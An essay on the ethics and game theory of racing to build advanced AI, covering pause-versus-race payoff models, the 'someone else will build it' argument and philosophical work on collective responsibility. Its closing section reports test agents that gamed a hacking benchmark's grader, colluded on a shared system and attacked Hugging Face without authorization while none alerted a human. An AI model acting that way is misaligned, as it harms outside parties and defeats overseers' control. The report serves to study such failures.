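Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on winning being decisive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be. Supporters of racing therefore face a dilemma, because a decisive prize makes the race very dangerous and a smaller one makes it less worth winning. But advanced AI might bring huge profits and a useful military edge without threatening anybody's nuclear deterrent, which would make racing attractive and war unlikely. This case is close to what investors in AI companies are paying for, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it aside because they count something as a race to AGI only if the winner could dominate everyone else.

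### How bad a disaster would have to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a disaster has to be before a self-interested state would rather pause. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and four quantities determine their payoffs:

- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − W, so if W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
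- s is the level of safety. A state that pauses has an s of 1 and runs no risk. A state that races has an s of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster.
- σ (sigma) measures uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead matters.

A state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where r is the rival's level of safety. C appears in both halves because a disaster hurts the loser as much as the winner.

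Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴮ), where B = (1 − s)/σ and e ≈ 2.718. When s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the racer has an 81.8% chance of winning.

Now let W be 1. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5. If only one races, it can expect 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. If both race, each can expect 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses while its rival races can expect 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C, where 0.182 is its chance of still finishing first with a safe system. Against a racing rival, pausing is therefore better once C is above about 8.9.

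| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | Race against a pauser | Pause against a racer | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable (Trust). Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

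For equal rivals, the lower threshold is W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(2(1 − s)) − 1, and the upper one is sW(eᴮ − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1. Roussel and colleagues do not report the payoffs above or the thresholds below, which are calculated from their formulas.

| Assumption changed | Both race if C is below | Each pauses regardless if C is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
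| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk (s = 0.95) | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 50% risk (s = 0.5) | about 0 | 73 |

In the last row, a greater risk makes states less willing to pause alone because the model ties risk to speed. A state that accepts a 50% risk also gets a much bigger boost, and beats a pausing rival more than 99% of the time. Winning at that risk is worth so little that neither state wants to race if the other pauses. But a state that pauses while its rival races has almost no chance of finishing first, so it gives up its influence over the outcome without making it any safer. Trust that the other state will pause therefore matters more when the risk is greater.

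Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, and a higher σ only makes it harder to predict which. That makes σ much like luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where luck also made the race safer. To represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, the model would need a third outcome in which nobody wins.

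The 15% risk is a rough guess. Roussel and colleagues base it mainly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 38% and 51% figures are shares of respondents, so they don't directly measure how likely a disaster is.

### When one state is ahead

The results change when the rivals are unequal. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost a state gets from racing, and the other numbers are as in the first row of the table. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins 88% of the time.

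With this lead, both states race if C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster than to gain from a boost. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.

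A lead therefore raises the level of C at which a joint pause becomes possible, but lowers the level at which the pause no longer depends on trust. Equal rivals can keep up a joint pause once C reaches 1.6, but they have to trust each other until it reaches 8.9. With a lead of 0.2, both levels are 3.6, because from that point the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best to pause as well.

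Roussel and colleagues believe that states are coming to regard disaster as worse than they once did. They cite public letters by researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the national safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that more people worry about AI, but much weaker evidence about how governments weigh disaster against losing the race. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI explains the paper in plain language in *The Selfish Moratorium*, where the researchers concede that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

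### Whether the fear of losing changes the game

Many people who think a race is inevitable stress how terrible it would be to lose. The writer Hunter Ash, for example, argues that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same act. So a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a system that worked. Ash concludes that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

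The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, answers Ash with a simple model. If neither side builds, both get 0. If one builds alone, it wins a payoff of V unless it loses control of its system, in which case both sides lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, which it does with probability p.

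When the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p)V − pD. This is negative if p is greater than V/(V + D), which makes mutual restraint stable. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, roughly Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

This formula doesn't include the harm of losing the race. If both sides hold back, neither loses, so fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. By the same reasoning, a rival would have no reason to start the secret project Ash worries about, provided that the rival shares the same view of the risk.

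But a side does need more trust in its rival when losing would be worse. Suppose p is 15% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be about 84% sure. Ash's fear is therefore a reason to want better evidence about the rival, but it doesn't show that an agreement would be pointless.

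In both the essay's model and Roussel and colleagues' model, joint restraint is stable if the shared disaster is large enough. The models differ on what happens when one side pauses and its rival keeps going. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that pauses can still finish first, and a joint pause ends with one side building a perfectly safe superintelligence. Such a pause isn't much like a moratorium, which would stop both sides from building superintelligence.

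Suppose instead that pausing means stopping, and that each side values a joint stop halfway between victory and defeat. With equal rivals, a W of 1 and a 15% risk, joint restraint is then stable when C is above about 2.3 rather than 1.6, because a lone racer is now certain to win. There is no longer an upper threshold, because a state that stops alone has no influence over the outcome. The essay's model also has no upper threshold unless disaster is certain. Safe Harmony between equal rivals therefore depends either on the optimistic assumption that a cautious state could still win or, as in the earlier harmony game, on a second racer adding to the danger.

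According to the essay, most Western AI executives take doom seriously enough for an agreement to make sense. Amodei's and Musk's estimates of its probability are high enough if they consider doom more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The evidence for the others is weaker. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible". A commenter on the essay adds that AI might let a leader escape ageing, which could make winning nearly as good for that leader as doom would be bad.

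### Why a self-interested state might race anyway

A joint pause can be stable and still fail because the rivals don't trust each other. In Roussel and colleagues' model of equal rivals, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. The minimum probability is 20% when C is 5 and about 79% when C is 2.

A pause may also become harder to keep over time. Roussel and colleagues model a single choice by each state, but they expect that in a longer game, states would pause only until being first was worth more to them than further safety work. A pause that was easy to start could therefore break down when both sides were close to finishing. If the rivals can also attack each other's projects, as in Root's simplest model, each may prefer sabotage to restraint.

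Leaders may also think the danger is small. If a leader believes that racing carries a 1% risk rather than 15%, and the boost in speed is the same, C has to be above about 38 instead of 1.6 for that leader to join even a pause that its rival was certain to keep. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

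Even leaders who believe in the danger might race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind. Some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", and an official who felt the same way about AI would have a W close to 1 and a fairly low C. Such preferences are not irrational. If they are common among leaders, the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Katzke and Futerman believe.

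A trailing state has its own reason to gamble, as in Subversion, but the risk also grows with the number of developers who might gamble. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that their system was safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 65%. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. But few of those 72 projects could have afforded to build a leading system, so the survey is probably a poor guide to how many dangerous competitors there are.

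Some people want to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment and doing more work on alignment. This is a serious argument, since a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful in several of the race models. Rendall and colleagues reply that the argument assumes China would let the United States get that far ahead without attacking, and that the United States would then choose to spend its lead on safety. The second assumption seems weaker, because a government that had justified years of racing by the need to win would find it hard to slow down just before winning.

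A state's choice also depends on who makes it. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from policies that favour speed. They compare this with earlier cases in which interested groups exaggerated foreign dangers. Katzke and Futerman's warning about tyranny might also fail to deter the people deciding whether to race. Extreme concentration of power would be a disaster for most citizens, but those people might be among the few who expect to hold that power and so see it as an opportunity.

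Companies can be caught in a race that none of them wants. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect to lose, on average, from achieving AGI. The owner in the earlier example with a 15% background risk was in a similar position, and should welcome a rule that stopped everyone from racing.

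## The argument that someone else will build it, and its critics

A company can want a rule that stops everyone from building AI and still go on building until there is one. Its leaders usually explain this by pointing to rivals who would carry on without them. This is the replaceability argument, and several people have used a longer version of it to justify founding an AI company in the first place:

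1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. It would not arrive much later if we stayed out.
3. We would build it more safely, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise get there first.
4. So we should build it.

The weak form of the argument is that building does no harm, which is true only if the builder is no more dangerous than whoever would take its place. The strong form is that building does good, which requires the builder to be better than its replacement.

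A company can't easily rely on both forms of the argument at once. If builders are interchangeable, joining them does neither harm nor good. If builders differ a lot, a careful one may do good by joining, but a careless one can't excuse itself by saying the outcome would have been the same without it.

Both forms of the argument also treat the new builder as a replacement for another. When a chemist turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, the laboratory hires another, so one person does the work either way. But when a new company starts building AI, the existing companies don't stop. Even if someone else will build it, the newcomer adds a competitor, which in most models of a race makes everyone less careful.

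### Who has used the argument

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became evidence in a lawsuit between them. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. Altman had been wondering whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn pay like that at a start-up if it worked. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December.

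In the email, Altman states the first premise and hints at the third, but doesn't explain why Google would be worse. He said a little more in later emails. In June he wrote that the aim would be to use AI for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In November he planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI has published. At that stage, the case for OpenAI being safer was mostly about who would control the technology, not about a better way to build it.

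Musk feared DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 and that OpenAI's founders wanted to beat. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". But Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, shared the OpenAI founders' worries about AI, which he had called his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011.

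OpenAI's founders soon distrusted each other too. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, in a message that Internal Tech Emails also reproduces. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one. They objected that the control Musk was demanding over OpenAI would let him become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

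Musk left OpenAI and in 2023 started a rival company, xAI. He had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google and later complained about what it had become, according to Fortune (2023). Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity. According to Hagy (2023), that was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that shared human interests.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues had also left OpenAI by then, and founded Anthropic in 2021. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says the idea behind the company is to build AI carefully enough, and influence others enough, that the total risk from AI is lower than it would be without Anthropic. This is the strong form of the argument, and he states it as a claim that could prove false.

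Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, that China could still win, and, in one heading, that "The Free World Must Prevail". He relies entirely on the strong form, because he thinks American restraint could leave a dictatorship in control of the world, not that it would make no difference. Critics therefore have to argue either that China would hold back if the United States did, or that an American victory would be much less safe than he expects, and Katzke and Futerman argue both.

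### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the fullest current version of the argument. He says a careful company can change how its rivals build AI by publishing safety techniques for them to adopt, showing that responsible practices are possible, and explaining the risks in enough detail for the public to oversee the industry better. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

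Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. When such a person accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate choices, which he thinks is also why people underestimate it.

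Some of the industry's history fits this account. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to the abilities of its models. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. However, the British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit.

Recruits can also only push for practices they can see, and rivals will copy the cheap ones most readily. A company that keeps losing good engineers because it has no safety policy can write one in a few weeks. It would be much less willing to hold back its best model for six months, because that could cost it more than the engineers are worth. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but thinks candidates who want to show they would fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about,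 which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts people.

Amodei also admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company can push its rivals harder to improve, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

Mowshowitz builds his reply on these two admissions. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and it draws its rivals into both races. Even if rivals copied all of Anthropic's practices, which he considers inadequate for superintelligence, they would still be in great danger, and they would reach that danger sooner. He adds that a company doesn't need to lead if it can set an example from second place.

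A simple example shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a rival will finish a powerful system whatever anyone else does, and that system has a 20% risk of causing a disaster. A more careful newcomer could build one with a 10% risk. Only the first system finished matters, because its owner can use it to stop later ones or defend against them. Competition may make both companies hurry, which raises both risks. The rival may also copy some of the newcomer's precautions, which lowers the rival's risk.

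| | Newcomer's risk | Rival's risk | Newcomer's chance of being first | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer stays out | – | 20% | – | 20% |
| Joins, and nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Joins, and hurry adds 8 points | 18% | 28% | 50% | 23% |
| The same, but copying cuts the rival's risk by 8 points | 18% | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Stays in second place: hurry adds 3 points, copying cuts 5 | 13% | 18% | 25% | 17% |

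If the newcomer has an even chance of being first, its care cuts the overall risk by 5 points. Joining reduces the risk only if the extra hurry adds less than that, or if the rival copies enough of the newcomer's care to make up the difference. When hurry adds 8 points, copying has to cut the rival's risk by more than 6. In the last row, the newcomer does more good in second place than in the lead because it causes less hurry, even though it has less influence and is less likely to finish first. With other numbers, leading would be better.

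Nobody has measured any of these effects for Anthropic. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what its mission required. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, and sometimes doesn't. Even a perfect record of sacrifice would mostly be evidence that Anthropic was sincere. To know whether it has reduced the risk, we would need to know how much faster and how much more careful its rivals have become because of it.

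There is at least some evidence that competition makes AI companies hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot within months. OpenAI's founders had wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, but their success made Google move faster.

Amodei is also closer to Aschenbrenner on countries than his position on companies would suggest. One reason he gives for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He accepts a contest between countries similar to the one he rejects between companies. The two positions are compatible if democracies are far enough ahead to stay in front without rushing. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on this, Amodei thinks their lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions.

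### Whether anyone has to run

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, rejects the comparison with an arms race. In a classic arms race, she wrote in Time in 2023, two sides buy more and more weapons and neither gains, but a side that stopped buying would lose. Either side could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, she argued, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing would lead a side to lose.

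She prefers to compare AI to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that a sprint might break the ice, but "I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and Bob might sprint.

Suppose the ice has a 10% chance of breaking under the careful runner and a 20% chance of breaking under Bob. If she runs, Bob will certainly run too, and the chance that the ice breaks is 28%. If she stands still, there is only a 50% chance that Bob runs, so the chance that the ice breaks is 10%. Even if Bob were certain to run anyway, the chance would be 20% if she stood still. She is more careful than Bob, but her run can only increase the risk because it doesn't replace his.

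In the table above, a safe system that finishes first prevents the rival's dangerous one from doing harm, but in the ice example, reaching the far shore first doesn't keep the ice from breaking under Bob. The strong form of the replaceability argument therefore needs an additional premise, that the careful builder has a way to stop or neutralise the careless one. Amodei thinks well-built AI could help defend against badly built AI. If he is wrong, building more carefully than one's rivals isn't enough.

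Grace doesn't claim that standing still is always best. In Time, she lists what the answer depends on:

- how much safety going slower buys
- how much one side's precautions protect everyone
- whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster
- how much the danger rises when more people speed up
- how the others respond

She also points out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may make little difference to most of us, but it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. Talk of an arms race strengthens their case for continuing. If the race really is a trap, she thinks people should try to leave it by talking, making commitments that others can check, and lobbying governments.

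Another criticism is that the argument is self-fulfilling. Suppose three companies are in a trust dilemma, and each builds because it expects the others to build anyway. The first premise is then true only because the companies act on it.

Defenders can reply that this criticism doesn't help a company already in that position. If the other two won't stop, leaving alone changes nothing, however they came to think that way. That is a good reply about leaving alone, but the criticism still matters for what a company says and does in public. A chief executive who tells governments that nobody can stop AI makes it a little harder to stop, and someone who builds it only because others will should be among the strongest supporters of a rule that binds them all.

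One way to test how much a developer relies on this argument is to ask whether they would still have a reason to build AI if every rival offered to stop. Amodei supports a joint slowdown but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits he expects from AI, so he would still have a reason to build. The argument that someone else will build it is only part of his case, and critics who refuted it would still have to argue with him about the benefits.

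The third premise has a problem, because each builder tends to think it is the safest, and at most one can be right. People often overrate themselves in such comparisons. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of a group of American students thought they drove more safely than the group's median driver. Founders may be even worse judges of their own safety than drivers are. The argument gives people who doubt they would be safer than Google no reason to start a company to beat it, so those who do start one will include many who overestimate themselves.

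In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This answers the criticism better than most statements do, since anyone whose only aim is to keep AI in safe hands should be willing to make that promise. But OpenAI decides who counts as value-aligned, and founders who started a company because they distrusted everyone else may never find a rival who qualifies. An outside body that compared the companies' precautions would be a better judge.

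### When it makes no difference who does it

Philosophers discussed this kind of excuse long before people applied it to AI. Jonathan Glover's essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" came out in 1975 with a reply by M. J. Scott-Taggart, and in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. In one of its examples, a scientist who works on chemical weapons admits that it would be better if his country didn't do this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or a guard at a Nazi gas chamber, because there is always someone willing to take the job. Most people don't accept the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for consequentialists, who judge an act only by the difference it makes to outcomes.

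Glover first separates acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. He imagines 100 hungry bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each bandit takes only one bean from each bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers have again lost all their food. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, even if nobody could notice his share.

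Some acts usually have no effect but occasionally have a large one. If a shop orders chickens 25 at a time, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. On average, each customer causes the shop to order one chicken. Kagan (2011) and other philosophers think that most cases where people seem to make no difference are like this.

But this reasoning doesn't cover the scientist, as Venkatesh (2023) explains in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. The scientist's work may have a large effect. The only reason it makes no difference is that somebody else would do it if he refused, which Venkatesh calls pre-emption. If the replacement is certain, the expected difference is zero, and averaging doesn't change that.

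Replacement is rarely certain or complete. Venkatesh gives the example of a scheme that caps carbon emissions and lets firms trade permits. If one household uses less fuel, other people may buy the spare permits and burn more. But some emissions need no permit, so when a household cuts its emissions by a tonne, the total probably still falls, though by less than a tonne.

An AI researcher who resigns is probably in a similar position. The company will fill the job, but it may take a few months, or it may hire someone slightly less able or someone who would otherwise have worked for a rival. The argument should therefore depend on how much of the work would have happened anyway, and people who say "someone else would do it" often treat 90% as if it were 100%. When the risk is as large as extinction, the other 10% can matter a great deal.

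### Side effects and clean hands

Glover rejects some popular replies to the scientist, including the question "What if everyone did the same?" He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if every scientist did so only when someone equally good would otherwise take the job, the result would be the same as if they had all refused. Ignoring what others will actually do can also be dangerous. A country that disarmed because it would be best if every country did might be destroyed.

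He thinks the side effects of taking the job offer much more promising reasons to refuse it. The scientist could do something useful instead, whereas the person who would replace him might not. His colleagues may think better of weapons research if someone they respect joins it, and worse of it if he refuses on principle. If he refused, he could also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

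Side effects can also build on each other, in what Glover calls spirals. When a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, which makes still more people sell. Nobody knows in advance where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. A researcher's resignation, or a company's decision to hold back, might also make it easier for others to do the same. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had at least a small effect of this kind, because it led researchers at several companies to say publicly how worried they were.

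However, side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover describes a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and almost no chance of other work, who might do more good overall by taking the job. He accepts that the excuse is sound when the side effects are too weak, and adds, half joking, that it may sometimes be best not to publicise this. That is good advice for AI, because the more people believe that someone else will build it, the more likely it is that someone will.

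Bernard Williams strengthened the case for taking the job with a 1973 example, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* reprints in shortened form. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, badly needs work and has an offer from a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to someone likely to push the research "with greater zeal". So George could slow the research by taking the job, which is the strong form of the replaceability argument.

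The conclusion depends on whether George would be replaced. If there is a 10% chance that nobody else would take the job, his presence reduces the research only if his replacement would get at least 11% more done than he would. Similarly, an AI company that claims to be holding back a more reckless rival reduces the danger only if the rival would be worse by a similar margin, plus enough to make up for any rush the company causes.

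Williams doubted that George should take the job even if doing so would have better consequences overall. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do, and that people who ignore this lose their integrity. He also thought it unrealistic to expect George's choice to set a precedent, because his situation wasn't public enough. The founders of AI companies differ from George in this respect, because thousands of researchers, investors and officials watch what they do. Their decisions to build, and the reasons they give, probably influence many others.

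Glover isn't persuaded by the appeal to integrity. He calls the idea behind it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that one person's refusal to take part in a wrong may harm other people. If George's refusal leads to more and better chemical weapons, their victims won't be comforted to know that he had no part in making them.

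Glover thinks the principle appeals to us partly because we confuse judging people with judging acts. We can admire someone who refuses to do something terrible, and want more people like that, while thinking this particular refusal made things worse. So a person could admire Coxon for resigning and still think Evan Hubinger, who stayed, made the better choice. Someone can also stay from good motives and do harm.

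### Five builders who would all be replaced

Suppose five companies are building the same kind of system, and together they create a 15% risk of a disaster that would kall all eight billion people. There would be no risk if all five stopped, but if only one stopped, the other four would hire its researchers, rent its computers and serve its customers, and the risk would still be 15%.

Each company can truthfully say that its own decision to build adds nothing to the danger. Yet the five companies together have caused 1.2 billion expected deaths, and five contributions of zero cannot add up to that. Measuring only the difference each company made therefore misses the harm they caused together.

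Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a solution. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit concludes that even an act that harms no one can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the example of the five companies, that group is all five. It doesn't include a small firm that resells their systems, as long as the firm's choices would make no difference even in combination with theirs.

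This explains why the companies can't all be innocent. It doesn't follow that one company should withdraw on its own, since by assumption that would save nobody. Each company's obligations depend on what else it can do.

Suppose companies A and B both say, truthfully, that if they didn't build the system, others would. A publicly offers to stop if the other four companies do, and supports a law that would stop all five. B spends millions lobbying against the law. The excuse applies to B's decision to build, but not to its lobbying, because without the lobbying the law would have passed and the risk would have fallen from 15% to zero. A is much less to blame than B, although it builds the same system and makes the same profit. If the law would fail whatever B did, B's lobbying makes no difference either, but B still can't claim that it builds only because its rivals do.

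Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, reaches a similar result about blame in a different way. On this account, someone is to blame for an outcome if they cared too little about it and their lack of concern was one of its causes. An act can be a cause without being necessary, and it can make a bad outcome more secure even if that outcome would have happened anyway. If five companies are determined to build, one leaving reduces the number that must change their minds before the danger ends from five to four. Each company therefore has some reason to leave, even if its departure wouldn't lower the risk today. That reason seems weak if the remaining four will never change their minds, but stronger if one or two of them are wavering.

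The excuse also weakens quickly when replacement is incomplete. If the risk would fall from 15% to 14% without company A, its decision to build adds 80 million expected deaths. A could no longer claim to make no difference, and would need a benefit large enough to justify those deaths. If the risk would rise to 16% because a more reckless company would take over its business, A reduces the risk by staying, and has a better case than George. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether A's absence would lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. So would A, which has a strong financial reason to believe that the risk would rise.

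### What the defenders can still say

A defender can accept most of this and still object to the comparison with weapons. Glover's scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did his research, and he excuses doing it anyway by arguing that someone else would. Many AI builders think AI is worth building, because they expect it to cure diseases and reduce poverty if people build it well. They need the scientist's argument only to explain why their own company should build now, at this speed, when it would prefer everyone to go slower.

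Defenders can also say their critics ask too much of one company. Venkatesh recalls the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, where a factory owner who treated workers better would lose orders to one who treated them worse. Blaming the owner alone ignores the pressures that would put a similar owner in their place. Venkatesh thinks the answer to such problems may have to be political and collective, and AI companies make much the same point when they ask for regulation. But the largest AI companies have far more influence over the rules than a small clothing factory does, so they have less excuse for going along with the system.

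The most practical reply is that a careful company's departure could make matters worse. Its best safety researchers might join less cautious employers or leave the field, and governments would lose a company that knows the technology and can argue for limits against its own commercial interest. These losses are real, and they are the kind of side effects Glover described, except that here they count in favor of staying. They are largest for a company that uses its position to argue for those limits, and close to zero for one that only cites its rivals as a reason to go faster.

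## What AI systems have done when their obedience was tested

A careful company's case for building AI depends on whether it can control what it builds. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

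### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at the company and about 1,300 transcripts. These included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

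OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

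Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. One stuck agent found that it could leave notes in a shared system that supplied software to all the agents, and it asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

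Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the grader. Some hoped to find information about the grader on Hugging Face's servers. One agent found a way into the servers on July 11, and over 90% of the agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, which they had known how to produce for days.

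Most of the agents seem to have understood what they were allowed to do. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally acted on ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered that manipulative. But Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

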